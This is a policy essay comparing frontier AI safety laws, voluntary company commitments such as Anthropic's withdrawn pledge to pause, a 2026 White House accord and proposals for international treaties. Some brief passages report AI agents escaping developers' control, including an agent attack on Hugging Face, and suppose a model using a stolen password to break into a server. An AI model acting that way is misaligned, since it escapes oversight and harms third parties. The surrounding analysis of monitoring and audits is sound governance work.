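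SB 53 also defines the risk more precisely than the Seoul text did. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Unlike the Seoul text, the law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

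New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a much stricter limit than California's.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) largely agrees. The main addition is a yearly audit. According to Wilson Sonsini, large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance with the framework requirements, starting on 1 January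 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, and no American law had required this before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework duty also starts in 2028, while the whistleblower rules start a year earlier.

| Text | Who it covers | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies (2023) | The company that wrote each one | Capability levels and safeguards of its own choosing | None |
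| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | A public framework with thresholds; no release above them | None |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories with the most powerful models | A framework covering four named risks, sent to the AI Office | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | A public framework that the company must follow; incident reports | $1 million per violation |
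| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Much the same companies | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Much the same companies | Much the same, plus yearly audits | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while a first violation in any of the three states would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. Only the state attorneys general can seek these penalties. According to Wilson Sonsini, the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation.

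Lawyers disagree about how uniform these state laws are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine see a de facto national standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as effectively a national framework. The second view seems more accurate for the framework duty. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance, with the Illinois audit as the prominent exception, so a company could probably write one framework for all three states.

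### What happened to the promise not to deploy

Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that more than doubles a novice's success rate in a laboratory task related to biological weapons. A test shows that the new model triples it, and the company can't find a safeguard that works. What happens next depends on the text:

- Under the Seoul commitments, the company should withhold the model, but nobody can enforce this.
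- Under the EU's code, a signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it has set in advance. If they aren't, it has to reduce them first or keep the model off the market. This is the closest descendant of the Seoul promise.
- Under SB 53, releasing the model would break the company's own framework, which the law obliges it to follow. But the company could rewrite the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

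SB 53 therefore makes the Seoul promise enforceable only while a company chooses to keep it in its framework. The law doesn't itself forbid releasing a dangerous model. The AI Act doesn't contain the promise either, though it lets the Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

Legislators in both California and New York tried to write a ban. California's SB 1047, by the same senator as SB 53, would have prohibited the release of a covered model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated objection was to a different part of the bill, which selected models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report concentrated on transparency, independent checks and incident reporting. SB 53 came out of that work and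 had no ban.

The RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The amended version follows SB 53 and appears to have dropped it. Hochul presented her law as a common benchmark with California, which would explain the change, but technology companies had also lobbied against the bill, so alignment may have been only part of the reason. Morrison Foerster's summary of the Illinois duties includes disclosing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and undergoing audits, but not withholding a model.

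A statutory ban is also harder to write than the Seoul promise, which refers to thresholds that each company sets for itself. If a law did the same, a company could avoid the ban by choosing a high threshold. If the law set its own threshold, legislators would have to decide how much added risk is too much, a decision governments had put off at Seoul. The phrase "unreasonable risk" leaves that decision to a court, probably after the release.

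Courts might give voluntary standards some legal force without a new statute. Wildeford discusses an argument by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that existing American negligence law can hold developers responsible for harm. Judges who decide whether a company took reasonable care often look at what others in its industry do. If most developers withhold models that fail a certain test, a plaintiff could cite that practice after an accident against a developer that released such a model. Liability would still come too late for the worst harms, and it depends on the practice being common.

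### Did Seoul cause any of this?

The dates are consistent with company policies having led to the Seoul commitments and those commitments to legislation, but the record supports the Seoul step less well than the other two. Wildeford describes such a sequence as normal and compares it to aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices later became the basis of federal rules.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This is good evidence that the duty came from company policies. The law also allows for tiered thresholds, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already used in their policies. The company policies therefore pass both the wording test and the record test.

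The evidence that Seoul shaped the state laws is weaker. SB 1047 already required a written safety protocol when it was introduced in February 2024, three months before the summit. The most distinctive number in the state laws, 10²⁶ operations, came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it to decide which developers must report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remained in state law. Seoul's contribution to the American laws was probably indirect. It led more companies to publish frameworks, which made it easier for legislators to call the practice normal.

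The Seoul commitments may have mattered more for the EU's code. Under the AI Act, officials must take international approaches into account when they organise such codes, and the Seoul text was the most prominent one on frontier models. The code's rule on proceeding only if risks are acceptable is also closer to the Seoul text than anything in the American statutes is.

A lot of evidence supports the rival explanation, that the same group of experts shaped all these texts. In May 2023, before any company had published a framework, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities jointly proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide decisions on training and release. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both contributed to that proposal, later helped lead the groups that drafted the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani worked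 on both the code and the expert report behind SB 53. Much of the resemblance between the texts would probably exist even if nobody had signed anything at Seoul.

Expert opinion alone, however, doesn't explain which parts became law. Many experts wanted outside scrutiny as well as published plans. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them. California ultimately required roughly what leading companies already did, which suggests that existing practice determined what could pass, at least at first. Illinois has since adopted the audits. Shipping states similarly accepted double hulls on tankers nearly twenty years after rejecting double bottoms.

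Critics could reasonably say that the companies wrote the rules that now bind them, and this is largely true of SB 53's framework requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill and pointed out that it would formalise practices that several developers already followed. A company that already has a framework can comply with little extra effort, and it still chooses its own thresholds. The criticism is less convincing for the rest of the law, because no company had promised at Seoul to report incidents to a state within days or to accept fines. The industry was also divided. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against state rules, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code instead, a sign that the code had become a marker.

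### Why these laws are weak evidence for a treaty

All the binding texts that contain the framework duty are national or regional laws. They show that wording can spread from one legislature to another, but not that countries will agree to a treaty. California needed a majority in its legislature and its governor's signature, not the consent of Texas or China. A legislature can impose a text on a company that wants to sell in its market, but in the bargaining game between two countries, neither can impose one on the other.

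The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in either chain, and it adopted the definition but not the framework duty. It could hardly have drawn on the Seoul commitments, because the Council adopted it on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies made them. Negotiators found it much easier to agree on a definition of an AI system than on developers' duties. They took the G7's Hiroshima code for AI developers into account but left each party wide discretion. According to the explanatory report, a government can meet some of its obligations with guidance or other non-binding measures.

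Even similar laws use different concepts. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison finding that SB 53's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. A treaty drafter who wanted to combine the two would have to choose one set of concepts or write a new one.

Outside the United States and the EU, there is less binding law for a treaty to build on. Schwab and colleagues mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models, so for most of them a treaty with such a requirement would be the first law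 of its kind.

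## Do voluntary AI commitments still count when companies break or rewrite them?

State laws now require the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but most promises about AI are not legally binding, and companies have neglected or rewritten some of the best-known ones. Such promises can still be useful to later lawmakers. For example, when the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl, other governments responded by turning voluntary reporting guidelines into a treaty.

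### How companies scored on the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for example, to attack their own models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

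Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

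The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed what a company did.

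Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The figures apparently differ because Palantir gets zero in one count and full marks in the other. Companies averaged 34.4% on the promise to reward outside reports of flaws, and eight scored nothing. There was evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, but no such evidence for the other companies.

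Watermarking and similar ways of labelling AI-made content had the highest average, 92.2%, but companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks, which inflated the figure. The eight companies that make such models averaged 83.9%.

The overall average of 53.3% reflects public evidence of compliance, so true compliance could be higher or lower. A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights well and had good reason not to describe how. The vague wording of the commitments also led the researchers to score leniently. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

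### The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clearer case because the company announced the change. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment. The policy's safety levels implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

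Anthropic's main reason for the change, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If it paused alone, it might fall behind, which it thinks would itself be bad for safety. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Some stricter measures, such as a demanding level of protection against the theft of model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

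The AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was always open to revision, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But some employees had described the policy to outsiders as a firm commitment, and those outsiders had relied on it.

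The critics seem right on their central point, that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause under the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand. Such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and competition was always the most obvious reason it would. That doesn't make the decision wrong, because a lone pause could leave the world no safer if the rivals who would take the lead are less careful. The company is also better placed than most to know how far behind it would fall. But outsiders can't easily tell whether it acted out of concern for safety or just wanted to keep growing.

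### What a negotiator can still use

Treaty drafters can still use the old wording. It has both a trigger (capabilities exceed what safeguards can handle) and a consequence (training stops), which most AI declarations do not. Drafters would have to add what the original left to Anthropic: which safeguards are necessary, who decides that they are missing, and who decides when training may resume.

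Anthropic's explanation may be more useful than the clause. Like the replies UNCITRAL collected from governments that had not ratified the 1964 sales laws, it identifies the obstacle. Anthropic objected to pausing alone, and a binding agreement could remove that objection.

In the earlier example of two developers, each gets 3 if both test their models and 1 if neither does, while a developer that tests alone gets 0. Suppose an agreement to test takes effect only once both have signed, an inspector would catch any breach, and a penalty would make a breach unprofitable. A developer that signs gets 3 if its rival signs too, and 1 if the rival refuses, because then neither has to test. A developer that refuses gets 1 in either case. Signing therefore can't leave a developer worse off, whereas keeping an unconditional promise to test could leave it with 0 if its rival doesn't test.

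Conditional promises may also never take effect. France's ratification of the ILO's first convention, for example, was conditional on Britain and Germany ratifying it too, and it never came into force. A company that offers to pause if everyone else does risks little if it expects at least one rival to refuse. Negotiators would learn more from what Anthropic did when somebody proposed a rule requiring every company to pause than from its statement that it would welcome one.

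The withdrawal also makes the clause harder to revive. Opponents can point out that its own author found it unworkable, and the clause is a weaker focal point because everybody knows this. Supporters would have to persuade opponents that the clause failed because it lacked reciprocity, not because the idea of pausing was flawed.

### The White House accord of September 2026

Seven months later, on 29 September 2026, Anthropic's leader joined President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

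The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which sets out four layers of control and audit:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
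- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees repairs.

Suppose a model in training finds a password and uses it to enter another company's server. The monitoring software should raise an alarm, and the internal team should find out why the model wasn't stopped sooner. The auditor should assess whether the repaired controls would catch a second attempt, and the board committee should receive the team's and the auditor's reports. None of the four layers requires the company to inform the government or the public, or to stop training.

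Connor Martin, who used to negotiate legally enforceable security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, criticizes the pact's wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The companies say only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Martin argues that government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can show that such a statement is false. The companies use the firmer word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Martin also considers the text less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

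He is right about the main clause, but the closing lines are somewhat stronger. In them, the companies call the controls and audits critical and state that each company is "committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. That is a promise, but it has no date, measure of success or penalty. Kumari adds in *US AI accord* that the text names no common auditor or single testing method.

### What the companies have done since

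On 3 December 2026, after the accord was signed, administration officials met the six companies to discuss how to carry it out, and the White House announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

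Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for auditing standards. The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores on the 2023 commitments, but Nvidia and xAI were not members then.

The timetable makes the accord easier to check. In January 2027 anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, whereas in September there was no deadline for hiring one. But the timetable doesn't specify what the auditor must examine or who sees the results, so a company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly firm and giving it a narrow task.

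*Incumbent Advantage*, published in the newsletter AI Central, dismissed the accord as four things that every signatory already did. But the accord gave companies until the end of December to find a suitable auditor and internal team, which casts some doubt on this, since a company that already had both would not need the time. The accord may have asked at least some of the six to do slightly more than they already did.

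### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

US law may let regulators penalize a company for breaking a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which are those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has long applied this rule to companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

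By the same reasoning, a developer might be deceiving customers if it told them that independent auditors check its models but had hired none. The argument is strongest for specific statements of fact, weak for statements about what a company believes it should do, and only somewhat better for the line saying it is committed. The December deadlines would help the FTC less than they seem to, because they appeared in a White House statement. The agency would probably have to show that the company had made the claim to its customers and that those customers cared about it.

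The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. The next day, however, the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to AI Central, it concerns how the companies contained their AI agents and what they disclosed about the incidents. The newsletter also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

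Under this rule, even an eager FTC could only check whether a company's conduct matched its words. It could not demand more safety than the company had promised. Anthropic probably deceived nobody by dropping its pause openly, as long as it stopped advertising the old policy. California's law has the same limit, because a company can rewrite its framework. Companies that fear such cases may promise less, which would leave later drafters with vaguer texts to borrow from.

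### Building block or substitute?

Supporters see the accord as something to build on. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to codify the steps in laws or regulations as the technology evolves.

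But that sentence is weaker than its 2023 counterpart, which said the companies intended to follow their commitments until regulation arrived. The accord acknowledges only that regulation might one day make sense.

Critics of the "morally binding" AI pledge think its purpose was to avoid regulation. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who reads the text as beginning "We agree not to be regulated". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. The vice president gave these critics some support at the event by praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

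The accord also fell short of what some of its signatories had just asked for. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for regulation of all American frontier developers, with outside audits and evaluators working permanently inside the companies. He had also wanted the industry to slow down, but the accord, as Marcus noted, does not mention pace.

It is still hard to show that the accord prevented a law, because Trump already opposed federal legislation and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. The accord may do more harm later if an accident creates demand for legislation and the companies can reply that a system already exists.

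The building-block view is stronger for external audits. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, so companies that hire auditors by the end of 2026 will have about a year of practice first. Exporting and importing countries had a similar trial period with the rules on hazardous chemicals. A future Congress could then call audits normal practice, as California's legislators did with safety frameworks. Representative Ro Khanna has already asked for the next step, having the auditors report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Although he considers the accord inadequate, he is using it as a marker.

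Whether codification would strengthen the rules depends on which laws it replaced. A federal law that copied the four layers but also overrode state laws, as Congress has tried to do before, could remove the incident reports and fines that California, New York and Illinois now impose. AI Central also objects that the six companies would have written the rules in advance to suit themselves, while smaller developers would have to build the same systems from nothing. That worry is fair for board committees and internal audit teams, but limiting the duties to the largest developers, as the state laws do, could reduce it.

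The White House created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline in the companies' timetable. It will be an early test of the critics' argument, which will be weaker if the report recommends writing the four layers into law.

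### How much a broken promise should lower trust

A broken promise is evidence that a company is unreliable, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the company broke it. Suppose a negotiator thinks a developer is 70% likely to be reliable, and that reliable developers break one costly promise in ten while unreliable ones break six in ten. After a breach, the negotiator should lower that estimate to 28%. But if competition is so fierce that even reliable developers break four in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 61%.

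Anthropic's case has features of both. It announced the change, gave its reasons and kept its existing safeguards, which suggests that it was responding to its circumstances. But it had presented itself as unusually committed to this promise, and those circumstances were easy to foresee.

A broken promise also damages trust in other companies. If the developer with the best-known promise to pause couldn't keep it, people have less reason to believe a similar promise from a rival that has staked less of its reputation on safety. This loss of trust matters most for the next voluntary text, such as the accord. It matters less for a treaty, because states would be the parties and their inspectors would not have to take a company's word. It could help a treaty's supporters, who can argue that voluntary promises have been tried and have not worked. It would also push negotiators to ask for stricter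 inspections, which some governments would resist.

### Which duties need more than a promise

Companies' record on their voluntary commitments can also help lawmakers decide which duties need enforcement, even if those lawmakers trust all the companies. They will probably need inspections or penalties for duties that companies neglect or drop, but a binding rule may need little enforcement where companies already comply without pressure.

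| Promise | What happened | What a binding rule would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | All 16 companies did so | Little, since the reports help to sell the model |
| Label AI-made images and audio | 83.9% average among companies that make them | A shared technical standard |
| Give governments non-public information about risks | Public evidence for 2 of 16 companies | A named agency to receive it, with protection for trade secrets |
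| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% on average | Confidential inspections |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic withdrew the pledge | The same duty for all rivals, with penalties |
| Hire an external auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 | Qualified auditors who report to a public body |

The entry on model weights shows why low scores need interpreting before anyone attaches penalties to them. Some of the companies that scored zero hardly develop models, so they had little to protect. Others may have kept quiet for security reasons. Wang and colleagues recommend aiming each commitment at the right kind of company, stating what evidence would satisfy it, and letting the public check. Public checking suits weight security badly, because publishing the defences in detail would help a thief. An inspector who sees the details and publishes only a verdict would work better.

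Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who would check the auditors under the White House accord. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules for auditors. Her concern is still reasonable, because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. The Maritime Labour Convention handles a similar conflict of interest by letting foreign ports inspect ships that their flag states have certified. AI has no equivalent yet, and the accord does not create one.

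## Could today's international AI declarations become the basis of a binding agreement?

Port officials can inspect foreign ships because governments agreed to it by treaty. Only governments could give outside inspectors a similar right over AI developers. In 2026 they had four possible starting points for such an agreement: a declaration by Finland and Norway, a new organisation led by China, the Council of Europe's convention, and talks between the United States and China. Most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese, but only the talks include both countries, and they have produced the least text.

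### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), a short declaration with 22 signatories. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the signatories represent 20 countries. The president's Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of Finland, 2026), gives the same figure. Press counts differ partly because of these signatures. A day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21, so another country had probably joined. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* described Singapore as the only Asian country involved, but the list also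 includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Britain may be closer to the group than its absence suggests, since in November it issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance.

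The leaders address companies, governments and the UN's members in turn:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross "capability thresholds".

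The request to companies would need the most rewriting. A company can't make testing mandatory for its rivals, so a treaty would have to oblige each state to require tests from the developers under its control. The request to the UN's members is more ambitious, but it asks them only to "explore" the idea, which a government could claim to have done after very little work. Nobody has proposed a number or a test result for the thresholds.

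The incident reporting clause is the closest to treaty language, because the nuclear notification treaty already provides a model for such a duty. But the leaders did not define a serious incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports, so for now the declaration is closer to a list of topics for negotiation than to a draft treaty.

It also has no staff. Støre wants an institution he compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Until such a body exists, the UN is the obvious host. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres supported the initiative and welcomed a brief on loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI. That panel could advise negotiators on thresholds, but a treaty would still need a group of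 governments willing to start talks.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China proposed its own international body in July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

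By November the organisation had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China's legislature had just become the first to approve the agreement. The other 37 members had signed it but still had to approve it.

Unlike the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, this agreement creates an institution. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will be headquartered in Shanghai. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists more international cooperation, wider access to AI technology, and safe and trustworthy AI among the organisation's aims. According to EconoTimes, China wants it to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity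 in poorer countries.

None of these aims limits what a developer may build or release. Later drafters could adopt an institution from the agreement, but it is a much less promising source of safety duties.

An organisation can take on stricter work after it is founded. The IAEA began in 1957, largely to promote peaceful nuclear energy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection duties only after 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union supported both steps. But a Shanghai organisation without the United States would have no authority over American developers.

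### A treaty four ratifications short

The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of the four that already sets out legal duties concerning AI systems. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026: fifteen Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it. The EU's ratification counts toward the five needed for the convention to enter into force, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member.

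The governments behind the Finnish-Norwegian call could supply all the ratifications the convention still needs. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU. Of the other twelve, Norway, Iceland, Moldova and Canada have signed the convention but not ratified it, and three of those four are Council of Europe members. If all four ratified, the convention would have exactly the five ratifications it needs. According to LexBlog, it would then take effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. If the last of the four ratified on 10 January 2027, the convention would bind its parties from 1 May.

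So Norway has called for a new international institution but has not ratified a treaty it signed two years earlier. The delay may only be due to the domestic work that ratification requires, but Portfolio also suggests a political reason. Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will start to interpret it and monitor how governments apply it, and some governments may prefer to get credit for signing without facing that scrutiny.

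Several duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention are precise enough to copy into a later agreement. According to the Council, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. A visa applicant rejected by an AI system, for instance, should get enough information to challenge the decision and be able to complain to an authority. Parties must also assess risks repeatedly and be able to ban or suspend certain uses.

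These clauses protect people from decisions made about them, but barely address models that might escape a test or help someone build a weapon. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also leaves out research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and a break-in at a company's servers isn't obviously a human-rights matter, so the convention probably wouldn't have applied even if it had been in force.

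Parties also differ in how they treat companies. Under Article 3 (reproduced on lagen.nu), each party declares how it will deal with private actors. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", and the EU relies on its AI Act. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activities to limit the convention's effectiveness. The exemptions probably helped to win signatures, including that of the United States, just as the vague definition of a "genuine link" was meant to win signatures for the agreement on ship registration.

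### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. China confirmed both, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A treaty would need a more precise definition than either term provides.

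The channel resembles the contact points in the nuclear guidelines. Reports of the two governments' accounts mention no definition of an incident, no deadline for raising one and no list of facts to share. Officials could settle these details without a treaty, and the result would be a useful draft for one.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general version from the Chinese news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

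Bessent also described the rule in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general ordered an air campaign and an AI system then picked each target and fired without anyone checking, the campaign would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but the strikes would break the first.

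Negotiators would have to choose a version, define "major" and decide what involvement means. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is only formally involved in each decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

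An older understanding would be easier to write into a treaty than the 2026 one. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. The 2024 understanding covers a single, identifiable decision that both governments have strong reasons to keep for themselves. The 2026 understanding covers far more, but its wording depends on one official's television interview.

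### The four compared

| | Finnish-Norwegian call | World AI Cooperation Organisation | Council of Europe convention | US-China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable text | Three general requests; incident reporting is the most specific | Basis for an institution; no safety limits among its stated aims | A full treaty, with little on frontier AI | Short accounts of the dialogue and channel; nothing written on military decisions |
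| Main powers | Neither | China only | The United States signed but has not ratified; China is absent | Both |
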